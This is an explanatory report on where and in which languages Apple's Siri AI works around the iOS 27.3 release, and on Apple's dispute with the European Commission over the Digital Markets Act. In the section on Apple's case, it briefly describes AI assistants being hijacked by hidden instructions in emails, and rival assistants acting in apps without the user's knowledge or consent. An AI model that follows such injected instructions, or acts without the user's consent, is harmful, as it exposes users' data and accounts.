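# Where Siri AI can be used, and in which languages, around the iOS 27.3 release

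## What Siri AI is and where it works

Siri AI is the rebuilt version of Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones, tablets, computers and watches. Apple announced it on 8 June 2026 and opened it to the public in English on 14 September. In early December 2026 it worked in most countries, but not on iPhones, iPads or Apple Watches in the European Union, and Apple did not offer it on any device in mainland China. It also did not support several languages, including German.

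Siri AI may therefore be unavailable because Apple doesn't offer it where the user is, or because it doesn't work in the user's language. Someone with a MacBook in Munich faces only the language limit, and can get around it by switching the Mac to English. Someone with an iPhone in Dublin faces only the regional limit, which changing the language won't fix. Someone in Munich who uses an iPhone in German faces both limits.

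### What the new assistant does

Apple (2026), in its launch release, describes Siri AI as an assistant that holds a conversation, takes follow-up questions and draws on the user's messages, emails and photos. The older Siri mostly handles single commands, such as setting a timer or calling a contact. A user can ask Siri AI to find the restaurant a friend recommended in a text, or a hotel confirmation number in an old email. It can also work with what is on the screen. For example, someone who gets a message about a potluck can ask for ideas on what to bring, then tell Siri to add a recipe to the Notes app. For general questions, such as when the next solar eclipse is due, it looks up current information on the web.

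An assistant like this needs much more access to a phone's private data and other apps than one that sets timers. Apple and the EU's regulators are in a dispute over that access.

Apple credits the new abilities to its own Apple Foundation Models, which run partly on the device and partly on servers, under a privacy system called Private Cloud Compute. Siri AI also uses Google's technology, although the launch release does not mention Google. 9to5Mac, an Apple news site, reported in September that Siri AI uses Apple's partnership with Google to offer a more capable assistant based on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. PhoneArena's *Want the new Siri AI?* (2026) identifies the models as Google's Gemini.

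Siri AI runs on top of Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its wider set of AI features, which includes photo editing, notification summaries and live translation. The two are easy to confuse, but Apple Intelligence is much more widely available. It supports 16 languages, including German, and many of its features work on iPhones in the EU. A German customer's new iPhone can support Apple Intelligence in German but not have Siri AI.

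Siri AI is also still in beta, meaning that Apple offers it for general use but treats it as unfinished. Apple's support pages still called it "Siri AI (Beta)" in November. Apple released this year's system updates to the public on 14 September (Apple, 2026), and Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish* gives the same date for the assistant's wider launch in English. Updates since that launch have added new abilities. The 27.2 update, released on 26 October, lets the assistant recall earlier conversations, such as one in which it recommended a restaurant (Washenko, 2026, *Apple adds more Siri AI tools in its 27.2 system updates*).

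### The EU law in the background

Apple attributes the gap in the EU to the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law that sets competition rules for the largest digital platforms. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces it. The DMA also requires support for third-party app stores and alternative payment systems, according to TechNode's *Apple delays AI-powered Siri in EU and China over regulatory hurdles* (2026).

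A company with these duties is called a gatekeeper under the DMA. The duties apply only to named services. For Apple, those include iOS and iPadOS, the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad, but not macOS, which runs the Mac.

One of the duties is interoperability, which means letting other companies' products use the same system features as the platform owner's own products. For assistants, the question is how much of Siri AI's iPhone access Apple must also give to rivals. Apple argues in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that regulators are demanding unsafe access. The Commission replies that holding Siri AI back is Apple's decision alone.

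### What a user needs

Siri AI works only on certain devices. The oldest iPhones that qualify are the 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max from 2023, but the standard iPhone 15 does not. All iPhone 16 and later models qualify, as do the iPhone Air and the folding iPhone Duo. iPads and Macs need an M1 chip or later, except for recent iPad mini models and the MacBook Neo, which use other chips. Siri AI also works on the Vision Pro headset and on the Apple Watch Series 9, Ultra 2, SE 3 and later models, though all the watches depend on an iPhone. A few extras, such as more expressive voices and more accurate dictation, need newer hardware, for instance an iPhone 17 Pro or a Mac with an M3 chip and 12 GB of memory.

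The device must also run version 27 of its operating system and have room for the AI models. According to Apple's support page *Get started with the next generation of Apple Intelligence*, the models take up to 14 GB on the newest devices and up to 8 GB on other iPhones, iPads, Macs and Vision Pros.

The device and Siri must also be set to the same supported language. A user who changes only one setting can lose Apple Intelligence until the two match again and the new language has downloaded. Siri AI supports fewer languages than the 16 available for Apple Intelligence, and Apple is adding more in stages.

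Region is the least clear condition, because Apple could determine it from the country of the user's Apple account, the device's physical location, or where the device was bought. For mainland China, Apple's rule uses all three. Apple Intelligence does not work on a device bought in mainland China. On a device bought elsewhere, it is unavailable only if the user is in mainland China and their account country is also mainland China. A visitor to Shanghai with an American iPhone and an American account therefore keeps the features. A Shanghai resident with a Chinese account and an iPhone bought in Tokyo does not have them at home, though by Apple's wording they should work on a trip abroad. The rule covers Apple Intelligence as a whole, and Siri AI runs on Apple Intelligence, so Siri AI is also unavailable wherever the rule blocks Apple Intelligence.

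The same support page contains no such rule for the EU. Apple refers there to "users based in the EU" without explaining whether that depends on the account, the location or something else. Apple does say that Apple Intelligence keeps working when a user travels to other regions, which suggests that crossing a border does not by itself turn features off. But it says this about Apple Intelligence in general, without mentioning Siri AI or the EU.

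A post on Apple's developer forum, *No Siri AI in visionOS 27 with a non-US Apple ID*, hints that the account's country matters. A tester of the early Vision Pro software reported that Siri AI did not appear for people with non-US accounts, even with the headset in English and the country set to the United States. According to the post, many French owners with French accounts had the same problem. The evidence is thin because it comes from users of a test version, and the poster reported the problem to Apple as a fault, since Apple promises Siri AI on Vision Pro to people in the EU. It would be unwise to buy an iPhone outside the EU just to get Siri AI, because the only rule about place of purchase on Apple's page concerns China.

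Siri AI sends some requests to servers, and Apple limits how many of these a user can make each day, even if the user meets every condition. The limit can vary with the complexity of the request and with demand. Apple plans to sell expanded access, and according to Engadget it will come with the company's paid iCloud+ storage plans.

### Availability by device and region

The table shows the position on 7 December 2026. "Yes" assumes a supported model, version 27 of the operating system and a supported language.

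| Device | European Union | Mainland China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | No | No | Yes |
| iPad | No | No | Yes |
| Apple Watch | No | No | Yes, with a paired iPhone that has Siri AI |
| Mac | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vision Pro | Yes | No | Yes |

The EU exclusion does not apply to the Mac and the Vision Pro because the gatekeeper duties do not cover their operating systems. Early reports disagreed about the Apple Watch, which one might expect to be exempt for the same reason. On the day of the announcement, Mayo (2026) wrote in *The new Siri won't be available on iPhones in the EU* that Siri AI would launch in the EU on the Mac, the Vision Pro and the Apple Watch. Less than nine hours later, Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) listed the watch among the excluded devices.

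Bloomberg's version is correct. Apple says Siri AI is unavailable in the EU on watchOS, the watch's operating system, as well as on iOS and iPadOS. Siri AI on the watch requires a paired iPhone that also has Siri AI. iPhones in the EU do not have it, so it does not work on the watch there, regardless of what the DMA requires of watches. Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* gives the same explanation. Having a Mac with Siri AI does not help, since the watch pairs with a phone.

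The dependence also fits Apple's design. David Clark, who directs watchOS engineering at Apple, told TechRadar that the company wanted a single Siri, the same on the watch as on the phone. Martin (2026), in *Apple veut un Siri cohérent sur tous ses appareils*, quotes the remark and points out the catch for readers in France and the rest of the EU.

The United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway and Iceland all belong in the "Elsewhere" column. In a footnote to its statement on the delay, Apple defines the EU as the 27 member states and lists them by name, and these four countries are not among them. Norway and Iceland do belong to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends much of the EU's market law to them and Liechtenstein. Apple withholds some features from the whole EEA, but the Siri AI delay covers only the EU. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Features You Can't Use in the EU* gives Tap to Share as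 an example of a feature withheld across the EEA. It lets shops exchange receipts, passes and customer details with a customer's phone during a payment.

There is more direct confirmation for the UK. The 27.3 update brings Siri AI to the HomePod mini 2, a small speaker that needs a compatible iPhone or iPad to run it. Schwarzenbach (2026), in *iOS 27.3 und Co*, names the UK, the United States, Canada and Australia among the first countries to get it.

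The language limit also applies outside the EU. A user in Zurich whose iPhone is set to German can't use Siri AI until both the phone and Siri are set to a supported language. Users in Iceland have to use a language other than Icelandic, which is not even among the 16 languages Apple Intelligence supports.

### What iPhone owners in the EU go without

The missing assistant takes a group of related features with it. On an iPhone in the EU, the owner does not get:

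- the conversational assistant itself, including its use of personal data, its awareness of the screen and its actions across apps;
- the Siri app, which keeps past conversations and syncs them between devices;
- Siri mode in the Camera app, for asking about whatever the camera is pointing at;
- the expanded version of Visual Intelligence, Apple's tool for searching and asking questions about images;
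- the new writing tools, which can draft a text from a short description and match the tone the user normally takes with each recipient.

iPad owners lose the same things apart from the camera mode, which Apple made for the iPhone. A person in the EU with both a Mac and an iPhone ends up with a split arrangement. Siri AI works on the Mac, but the user cannot pick up the conversation on the phone, although Apple advertises exactly that kind of switch.

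App developers in the EU also cannot test or use the new Siri AI features for their apps on iOS, iPadOS or watchOS. This affects even companies whose customers are elsewhere. For example, a Berlin firm that sells an iPhone app in the United States cannot use an iPhone in its own office to test how the app works with Siri AI.

In October Apple announced that it would not offer HomeView, its new $299 smart home hub, in the EU, because Siri AI is unavailable on iOS there. MacRumors reported that Apple gave no date for a change.

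People in the EU still have the rest of Apple Intelligence. Apple lists the advanced photo-editing tools, the redesigned image generator Image Playground and the new browsing features as available there on supported iPhones and iPads. People who do not have the Siri AI version of Writing Tools keep the earlier one.

### What the 27.3 update changes

Apple gave developers the 27.3 release candidate on 7 December 2026 but had not yet released the update to the public. A release candidate becomes the public version if no further bugs turn up (MacRumors, *Apple Seeds iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3 Release Candidates*, 2026). In *Apple verteilt iOS 27.3 und Co. als Release Candidate*, van Genabith (2026) expected the public release the following week.

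The update is a large one for people who already have Siri AI. *iOS 27.3* (Godard, 2026) describes dozens of small jobs that the assistant can now do in Apple's own apps, such as scheduling a message, unsubscribing the user from a newsletter, creating a calendar event with guests and a video link, or sorting tabs in Safari. *Siri AI opens to third-party apps in iOS 27.3 beta* (Hardy, 2026) reported on 3 November, the first day of testing, that developers at other companies could begin connecting their apps to the assistant.

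None of this reaches iPhones in the EU, which was the main point of the French technology site Clubic's coverage the next day. In *Siri AI va pouvoir agir dans toutes vos applications*, Golberg (2026) reported that any developer could now connect an app to Siri AI, and that the assistant would act inside such apps without the user naming them, but that Apple was still leaving France out. This is right for French iPhones and iPads, but the article's summary overstates the restriction by describing Siri AI as unavailable in "Europe". Siri AI is available on Macs and Vision Pros in the EU, and on iPhones in the UK and the other European countries outside the EU.

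Siri AI's language and regional limits changed little during a month of testing. *Erster Blick auf iOS 27.3* (Schwarzenbach, 2026) lists Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese among the update's new languages. On 1 December, mobiFlip's *Apple iOS 27.3* (2026) noted that German was not among them and that there was still no news about the EU. When the release candidate arrived six days later, van Genabith again described the assistant's new tasks as available only outside the EU.

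Levytam (2026), in *Apple Releases iOS 27.3 Beta and iPadOS 27.3 Beta to Developers [Download]*, linked the start of iOS 27.3 testing to the planned December launch of Apple Intelligence in China. That launch covers a core set of features and does not include Siri AI, so the Chinese column of the table does not change.

The update may also make the daily cap more noticeable. According to van Genabith, new usage limits take effect with 27.3, and some testers hit theirs after a few fairly simple requests. Apple had not yet made clear which limits would apply to whom.

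## The languages Siri AI supports and those still missing

On 7 December 2026, the public version of Siri AI worked in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. Test versions of the 27.3 update added Traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese. Apple had not announced a date for German, Italian, Dutch, Danish, Swedish or Simplified Chinese.

Apple (2026) lists all 16 of these languages for Apple Intelligence. After English, it added them in two main steps. The first came with iOS 18.4 and included German and Italian, according to The Star's *Apple's AI suite expanded to new languages but new Siri still missing* (2025). The second came with iOS 26.1, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26.1 Adds New Apple Intelligence Languages and Expands AirPods Live Translation* (2025).

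| Languages | Apple Intelligence | Siri AI |
|---|---|---|
| English | From the start | 14 September 2026 |
| French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish | Spring 2025 (iOS 18.4) | 26 October 2026 (27.2) |
| Traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish, Vietnamese | Autumn 2025 (iOS 26.1) | In testing since 3 November 2026, expected with 27.3 |
| German, Italian, Simplified Chinese | Spring 2025 (iOS 18.4) | No date |
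| Danish, Dutch, Swedish | Autumn 2025 (iOS 26.1) | No date |

### The October expansion

Apple gave the first part of the timetable at its September product event, where Lilian Rincon, its vice-president of AI product marketing, said five more languages would follow English in October, 9to5Mac reported. Until then, Apple had been testing the assistant only in English, according to Engadget.

On 16 September, two days after the English launch, Christoffel (2026) reported in *iOS 27.2 expands Siri AI to these new languages* that the first developer beta of iOS 27.2 supported Siri AI in several new languages. Apple released the finished update on 26 October, a few days before its promised deadline.

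*Siri AI Adds Languages* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Apple's short announcement of the release. Apple said Siri AI was available that day in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish, and would add Traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese by the end of the year. It also said that the EU exclusion still applied, but that it was working with the EU to find a way forward.

*Siri AI* (Nicolas, 2026), an article on the German Apple site ifun.de, pointed out that Apple had given no date for German support.

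### The four languages expected with 27.3

Apple promised the next four languages by the end of the year but didn't say which update would add them. mobiFlip's *Deutsch ist nicht dabei* (2026) linked them to 27.3 the next morning, and the test versions have since confirmed this. The first beta included all four, according to 新浪网's *苹果iOS 27.3扩展Siri AI* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina that relays a MacRumors report and puts the new total at ten languages.

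Four weeks later, MacDailyNews' *What's new in Apple's third betas of iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3* (2026) still listed the four languages in its summary of the third beta of 30 November. Apple's public testers received the same build a day later, according to Gizchina's *iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here, and iPhone Duo Owners Win Big* (2026). A Turkish speaker in Istanbul who is willing to run unfinished software can therefore already try Siri AI in Turkish, while everyone else has to wait for the public release.

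Apple sometimes removes a feature during testing. MacDailyNews notes that the redesigned Health app appeared in the 27.2 betas, disappeared before that update came out and returned in 27.3. Apple seems unlikely to remove the languages, since it has promised them publicly and the update has already reached the release candidate stage.

Apple also looks likely to meet the end-of-year deadline with time to spare. Gizchina expected a public release between 11 and 14 December if the release candidate arrived in the week of 7 December, which it did. The site based this on the equivalent updates of the previous three years, which all came out on 11 or 12 December. The October languages took 40 days to go from first beta to public release, and the same interval from 3 November ends on 13 December, within Gizchina's range.

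*Új nyelvekkel bővült a Siri AI az iOS 27.3-ban* (2026), from the Hungarian Apple site iTouch.hu, lists a completely different set of four new languages, namely German, Italian, Dutch and Russian. This is almost certainly a mistake. It contradicts Apple's announcement from eight days earlier and the later reports on the betas, and Russian is not among the 16 languages that Apple Intelligence supports. The article gives the correct total of ten, so it probably has the right number of new languages but the wrong names.

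Apple's October announcement, as Tsai quotes it, names languages without countries, which leaves unclear which regional variants Siri AI supports. Apple has sometimes treated variants separately. Apple Intelligence supported Portuguese from spring 2025, but MacRumors listed the Portuguese of Portugal as a new addition that autumn. "Portuguese" in the Siri AI announcement therefore may not include that variant.

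Traditional Chinese is a script used in both Taiwan and Hong Kong, but most people in Taiwan speak Mandarin and most people in Hong Kong speak Cantonese. It's unclear from Apple's wording whether someone in Hong Kong will be able to talk to Siri AI in Cantonese or only type to it. Apple also promised "Norwegian" without specifying Bokmål or Nynorsk, the language's two written standards.

### No separate expansion in mid-November

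There is no sign that Apple publicly released new Siri AI languages in mid-November 2026. Some accounts place an expansion then, but they most likely misdate the October one.

Tsai's blog may be the source of the confusion. The post "Siri AI Adds Languages" is dated 11 November but opens with Apple's statement that the 27.2 updates were "released today". A reader who takes "today" to mean the date of the post will date the release 16 days too late. The link below the quotation leads to Apple's October announcement.

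Apple's news list supports the earlier date, with "Siri AI is available in more languages starting today" under 26 October. The only November entry above it, from the 13th, is about the HomeView smart home hub going on sale.

In November, new languages appeared only in test software, with the first iOS 27.3 beta at the start of the month. The second beta, released mid-month, added no more. *What's New in iOS 27.3 Beta 2* (Levytam, 2026) summarises its main changes as Siri's access to health data and whole web pages, new locking options for the iPhone Duo, and daily limits on AI use, with no mention of languages. The four languages that MacDailyNews found in the third beta were also the same four as in the first.

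Some release dates also differ between sources by only a day. Nicolas describes 27.2 as released "today" in an article dated 27 October, and the Sina article does the same for the first 27.3 beta on 4 November. Apple publishes its updates during the day in California, when it is already evening in Germany and early the next morning in China.

### Why these languages came first

Apple did not explain the order when it announced the languages in September and October, so any explanation is an inference from the list.

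The order in which Apple added languages to Apple Intelligence may explain which ones Siri AI is gaining, but it doesn't explain which are missing. The five languages added in October were all in the first Apple Intelligence expansion, and the four expected in December were all in the second. German and Italian were also in the first expansion, but Siri AI still lacks them, even though it is about to support Norwegian and Vietnamese, which Apple Intelligence gained months after German.

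Apple also isn't slow to add languages in general. The two Siri AI expansions should be about seven weeks apart, compared with more than five months between the two for Apple Intelligence.

The missing languages are mainly used in the two places where iPhone owners can't get Siri AI in any language, the EU and mainland China. German, Italian, Dutch, Danish and Swedish are mainly languages of EU countries, and Simplified Chinese is the script of mainland China. French, Spanish and Portuguese, which Siri AI supports, have many speakers in the Americas. Apple may have started with the languages that would bring the assistant to the most iPhones.

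Scandinavia offers the best evidence for this. Danish, Norwegian and Swedish are closely related, and Apple Intelligence gained all three at the same time. Of the three, Siri AI is getting only Norwegian, even though Sweden has roughly twice as many people as Norway. Norway is the only one of the three countries outside the EU.

Two readers argued about this theory in the comments under Nicolas's article. One predicted that German would come only once Apple lifted the EU block, because all the languages supported so far also have speakers outside the EU. Another replied that German does too. The objection is fair, because Siri AI is available on iPhones in Switzerland, whose German-speaking part has about as many inhabitants as Norway. Macs in Germany and Austria can also run it. If Apple chose languages only by how many people could use the assistant, German should have come before Norwegian.

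The regional block is probably part of the reason some languages are missing, but it can't be the only one. Apple may also have found some languages harder to get right. An assistant that acts inside apps has to understand requests more reliably than a tool that summarises notifications, so Siri AI may not work well in German even if notification summaries do. Some critics see the missing languages as a sign that the product is unfinished. Apple has published nothing that confirms either idea.

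### How the two limits combine

Even if the EU block influenced Apple's choice of languages, the regional and language limits apply to users separately. The following cases describe the situation on 7 December for an owner aged 13 or over with a compatible device running the current public software. Nicolas reports that Apple excludes younger children.

| User | Device | Siri AI offered on it there? | Own language supported? | Result |
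|---|---|---|---|---|
| French speaker in Paris | Mac | Yes | Yes | Works in French |
| French speaker in Paris | iPhone | No | Yes | Does not work |
| French speaker in Montreal | iPhone | Yes | Yes | Works in French |
| German speaker in Berlin | Mac | Yes | No | Works only in another language |
| German speaker in Zurich | iPhone | Yes | No | Works only in another language |
| Norwegian speaker in Oslo | iPhone | Yes | Not until 27.3 | Works only in another language for now |

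For example, a Parisian with a Mac and an iPhone could use Siri AI on her Mac in September, but only in English. The 27.2 update let her use it there in French. Her iPhone got its update the same day but still had no Siri AI in any language.

French speakers in Montreal with an iPhone could already use Siri AI in English, and needed only the update to use it in French, which they have been able to do since 26 October. It is unclear whether Siri AI supports Canadian French as a separate setting, but this affects them only slightly, because they could choose the French of France instead.

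The Berlin Mac owner can get around the language limit by switching the whole Mac to English. Apple requires Siri's language to match the Mac's, so he can't keep German menus while speaking English to Siri.

The Zurich iPhone owner faces the same choice as the Berlin Mac owner, even though Switzerland is outside the EU. She may find it easier because French is also a Swiss national language, and a German speaker who knows it well could set the phone to French instead of English. Italian, another national language, would not work, so an Italian speaker in Lugano is in the same position as a German speaker in Zurich.

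A Norwegian speaker in Oslo can use Siri AI in English now and should be able to use it in Norwegian within days, once she installs 27.3. If she moved to Stockholm and Apple came to treat her as based in the EU, she would lose Siri AI on her iPhone but could still use it in Norwegian on a Mac. A Swedish speaker there would have to set his Mac to another language to use Siri AI at all.

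## Apple's case: EU law would force unsafe access for rival assistants

People in the EU can use Siri AI on a Mac but not on an iPhone, and Apple blames the Digital Markets Act. In a statement on 8 June 2026, the day it announced the assistant, Apple said that releasing Siri AI on iPhones in the EU would immediately oblige it to give rival assistants the same access to people's phones, and that it had no safe way to do this yet.

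### The argument

Apple's argument starts from how much Siri AI can access and do. It builds a semantic index of the user's messages and other data, so it can search them by meaning as well as by exact words. It can also act inside apps.

Apple says the regulators' "extreme interpretation" of the DMA would require it to give any virtual assistant direct access to private data and direct control of other installed apps. A rival's assistant could then read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act in any app. Apple says the assistant could do this on its own, without the user continuing to see and control what it was doing.

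Apple's main security concern is hijacking. It says security researchers have shown how attackers can take over AI systems to steal passwords and photos, or to permanently alter files and account settings. Even an honest company's assistant might read an email containing an attacker's hidden instructions and follow them.

Apple also worries about what rivals might do. Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, told the French technology site Numerama that a third party could read all of a user's messages, edit files, delete photos and act inside apps without the user's knowledge or consent. Apple suggested that advertisers would use AI to access the data, according to Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*, which quotes the interview in translation.

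Joswiak defends giving Apple's own assistant all this access on the grounds that Apple doesn't hold the data. In *Apple's Greg JOZ Joswiak talks the new Siri AI, Parental Controls* (2026), an interview with Trevor Long of the technology outlet EFTM, he said that personal information stays on the device, and that when a request has to go to Apple's servers, they keep the data only until the task is done. Apple would therefore be giving other developers information that it doesn't have itself.

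This is a serious point, because a rival with equal access would offer less privacy if it copied the user's messages to its own servers and kept them. But the risk depends on the terms of access. Joswiak said the Commission wants rivals to have the data "without any guardrails", while the Commission says any solution must meet EU privacy and security standards.

Joswiak said Apple had worked with Google to create new models, using some of the output of Google's most advanced ones, and that using Siri AI is not the same as using Google's Gemini service. On this account, Google helped to build the assistant but doesn't receive the user's messages, so its involvement may not weaken Apple's safety argument.

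### Why Apple says it cannot launch first

Apple says EU law would require it to give rival assistants access as soon as Siri AI became available in the EU. If so, Apple couldn't launch Siri AI there first and deal with rivals' access later.

Apple had made the same argument about other features in September 2025, when it said the DMA made it illegal to offer certain features to its own users before bringing them to other companies' products. Apple said that if it did, it would face a fine and might have to stop shipping its products in the EU. In one case, its engineers had not found a way to share the features without exposing users' locations. The features Apple has held back in the EU include iPhone mirroring on the Mac, live translation with AirPods and some location features in Maps, according to Reuters' *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook*.

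Apple also cited the DMA when it delayed the first Apple Intelligence features in the EU in 2024. Those features arrived some months later, according to eWeek's *Apple Delays New Siri AI for EU iPhone Users Over DMA Dispute* (2026).

### The Trusted System Agent

Apple's proposed solution was the Trusted System Agent, software that would sit between rival assistants and the phone. Apple says it would let them safely use the same features and capabilities as Siri AI on devices in the EU. According to a Financial Times description quoted by Gruber (2026), who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, a rival assistant could draw on personal information from the device without getting full access to the data. Bloomberg likewise reported that the proposal would protect privacy by limiting the data assistants could reach.

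Suppose someone asks a rival assistant for directions to the place where a friend suggested going swimming. With direct access, the assistant could search the user's messages itself. If it had to go through an intermediary, Apple's software would run the search and might return only the name of the place, so the rest of the conversation would stay private.

The example comes from Kyle Howells, whose reaction to Apple's announcement Tsai (2026) quotes in *No Siri AI in EU*. Apple hasn't confirmed that the agent would work this way, although the example fits the published descriptions. Howells thought the design would defeat the purpose of a rival assistant, because Apple's model would do the intelligent part of the job. If Apple's search missed the friend's message, a better rival model couldn't make up for it. It is therefore unclear whether Apple could limit the data and still give rivals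 the same capabilities as Siri AI.

Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and phase in the agent over 18 months. If Siri AI had launched with iOS 27 in September 2026 and the 18 months had started then, rivals might have waited until March 2028 for the complete system. That would have given Siri AI a head start, which is why the Commission called the plan a request for an exemption, according to Chan (2026) in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*.

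Apple had not built the agent. According to the Financial Times report of 1 July that Gruber quotes, Apple first proposed the idea in November 2025 and wanted assurances from the EU before starting work. Gruber writes that Apple sent a team, including engineers, to Brussels last winter to ask whether such a system would comply. By his account, the Commission told Apple to build the system first and said it would decide after hearing from Apple's competitors. Apple didn't want to spend up to two years on a system for the EU alone and then learn that it didn't comply.

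That is a reasonable commercial concern, but it also means Apple was asking the Commission to approve software that did not exist. In June, Apple told Numerama that none of its engineers were working on ways to open Siri AI to competitors. In a statement the same week, Apple had promised to "continue working" on bringing the features to the EU. Both statements can be true if Apple meant that it would keep negotiating and start building only once it had an assurance.

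### What Apple has and has not made public

Apple has published the purpose of the agent and the length of the rollout, but not the design.

| Question | What Apple has disclosed | What it has not published |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Rivals would get access through an intermediary | Which data it would pass on and which it would withhold |
| Actions in apps | Rivals would get the same capabilities as Siri AI | Which actions would need the user's approval |
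| Eligible companies | The system would be for virtual assistants in the EU | Any test a company would have to pass |
| Siri AI's own access | Siri AI would launch before the full system was ready | Whether Siri AI would ever have to use the same intermediary |
| Timetable | A gradual rollout over 18 months | Which functions would come at which stage |

Outsiders can't judge the proposal without these details. Michael Veale, a professor of technology law at University College London, and Jan Penfrat of the campaign network European Digital Rights both made this point to Hart (2026) for the Verge article *Apple wants Europe to blink*.

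Apple and a Commission official even disagree about how much detail Apple gave the Commission. Apple told reporters in June that its proposal was quite detailed. It said it had given regulators its plans for Siri AI and a technical proposal six months earlier, according to a Reuters report that Tsai quotes. The official, who was not named, told the Financial Times that Apple had offered a general concept, with no concrete proposal for how the agent would work. Gruber finds Apple more credible because it made its claim on the record. That does add some credibility, but Apple could settle the matter by publishing the proposal.

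### What the Commission turned down

Apple says that EU regulators "did not agree to any" of its proposals over several months. The Commission doesn't claim to have accepted one, but the two sides disagree about what Apple put forward. Ricardo Cardoso, a Commission spokesperson, told Hart that Apple had not developed proposals for solutions that complied with the DMA.

Apple refers to several proposals but describes only the agent and the phased launch. eWeek reported that, by Apple's account, the Commission had rejected both. Tsai reads Apple as saying only that the Commission refused to let Siri AI launch 18 months ahead of the finished system, not that it rejected the idea of an intermediary. If he is right, the Commission might still accept an agent that was ready on launch day.

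The Commission has since decided how Google must open Android to rival AI assistants, and its decision lets Google certify who may use five restricted features, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the gate*. The Commission had ruled out that kind of control in an earlier decision on Apple. The Google decision helps Apple's case that a platform owner should be able to impose safeguards. But vetting a company before giving it access is different from acting as a permanent intermediary between its assistant and the data, so the decision doesn't show that the Commission would approve Apple's agent.

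### Why the Mac and Vision Pro are different

If Apple adds Siri AI to the iPhone or iPad, it must give rival assistants equivalent access on those devices. It has no such obligation on the Mac or Vision Pro, because their operating systems fall outside the gatekeeper duties. The Apple Watch lacks Siri AI only because it depends on the iPhone.

Apple doesn't give this reason in its June statement, but its process for developers reflects the same legal distinction. In *Supported end-to-end testing route for EU-based developers targeting Siri AI*, Noel133708 asked on Apple's forum how to test the new features from inside the EU. An Apple engineer replied with a link to a form for requesting interoperability with "iOS and iPadOS".

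The different treatment of the Mac and iPhone has little to do with how private the data is. Many people have the same messages, emails and photos on both, and Siri AI can search them on the Mac in Paris or Munich. This is consistent with Apple's argument, since Apple considers its own assistant safe and objects only to giving rival assistants the same access. Pixel Envy still finds the privacy concern a little hollow, because macOS already lets people run third-party apps with fairly few restrictions. Apple is willing to sell a computer on which users can take more of these risks, but that doesn't show that the same freedom would be equally safe on a phone.

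### How Apple's tone changed

Apple made its case unusually publicly in June. It used part of its developer conference keynote, as well as press briefings, to explain why Siri AI would not come to iPhones in the EU. By contrast, Hart noted that Apple addressed the assistant's absence from China in a one-sentence footnote.

Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said in Apple's statement that the company was "deeply disappointed" and hoped to bring Siri AI to the EU eventually. He blamed the lack of a date on the regulators' "refusal to engage constructively" on solutions that preserved privacy and security.

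Joswiak was blunter, telling reporters that the Commission was asking Apple to run "a very risky experiment" on tens of millions of users. In the *Apple's Greg JOZ Joswiak talks the new Siri AI, Parental Controls* interview, he called the situation "heartbreaking" and said he hoped other governments would not follow the "failed European experiment". In remarks to The Verge, relayed by Gadget Hacks, he said the delay was not an effort to be "punitive" over the DMA and that Apple had worked hard to avoid it.

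Gruber (2026), who attended one of the June briefings, wrote that Apple had always been diplomatic in public about the DMA and the Commission and had never been "this strident" before. He saw no middle ground between the two sides.

By the autumn Apple had softened its language. On 1 July the Commission had described a call with Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, as constructive. Apple used similar language on 13 October, when it announced that it would not sell its HomeView smart home hub in the EU but said it was "working constructively with the EU in an attempt to find a path forward" (quoted in Olma, 2026, *Welcome Apple HomeView*). Schwuchow (2026), in *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*, saw a little hope in the new sentence and thought it sounded better than Apple's language in June.

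The change in October was smaller than it looks. Apple no longer accused the Commission of refusing to engage constructively, but Federighi had already spoken in June of engaging with regulators on "a path forward". Apple announced no agreement or new proposal, and Charlton (2026), in *Apple HomeView Won't Be Available in the European Union*, noted that it gave no timeline either. Apple's underlying argument was still the same on 5 December, when Thesis9's *Why Can’t You Buy Apple HomeView in the EU?* (2026) gave Apple's reason as the risk of opening users' data and apps to rival assistants without adequate safeguards.

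## The Commission's case: the law permits Siri AI and Apple chose not to comply

The European Commission answered Apple within a day. At a press briefing in Brussels on 9 June 2026, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products in the EU, and that Apple alone had decided to withhold Siri AI. He said Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption from its interoperability duties, which the Commission would not grant. Chan quotes him comparing the Commission to a police officer who "would not exempt a driver from respecting the speed limit".

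The Commission reads the DMA as allowing Apple to launch Siri AI whenever it likes, provided that rival assistants get equivalent access to the iPhone.

### The Commission's position

Regnier confirmed "a few contacts" between the Commission and Apple about Siri AI. In the longer transcript on Pixel Envy, he said Apple had been unable to develop interoperability solutions that met the EU's essential privacy and security standards. He rejected an exemption because other AI agents would not have had an equal chance of winning over iPhone users.

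The Commission also says in its *EU Citizens Q&A* on the DMA that the law has not stopped Apple from releasing Siri AI in the EU. It adds that rivals' access would require the user's consent, and that it is not for Apple to choose which AI tools people in the EU use. Lefebvre (2026) discussed the page in *Siri AI en Europe*, published on the French site MacGeneration on 18 August.

The Commission's strongest argument is that an exemption of 18 months or more might have entrenched Apple's position in the emerging AI sector. The DMA sets rules in advance so that regulators don't have to wait until a company has already shut out its competitors. The worry is plausible, because someone who has used Siri AI for 18 months has a store of past conversations in it and is used to how it works, so a rival would have to be clearly better for them to switch. But the Commission gives no estimate of how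 large this advantage would be.

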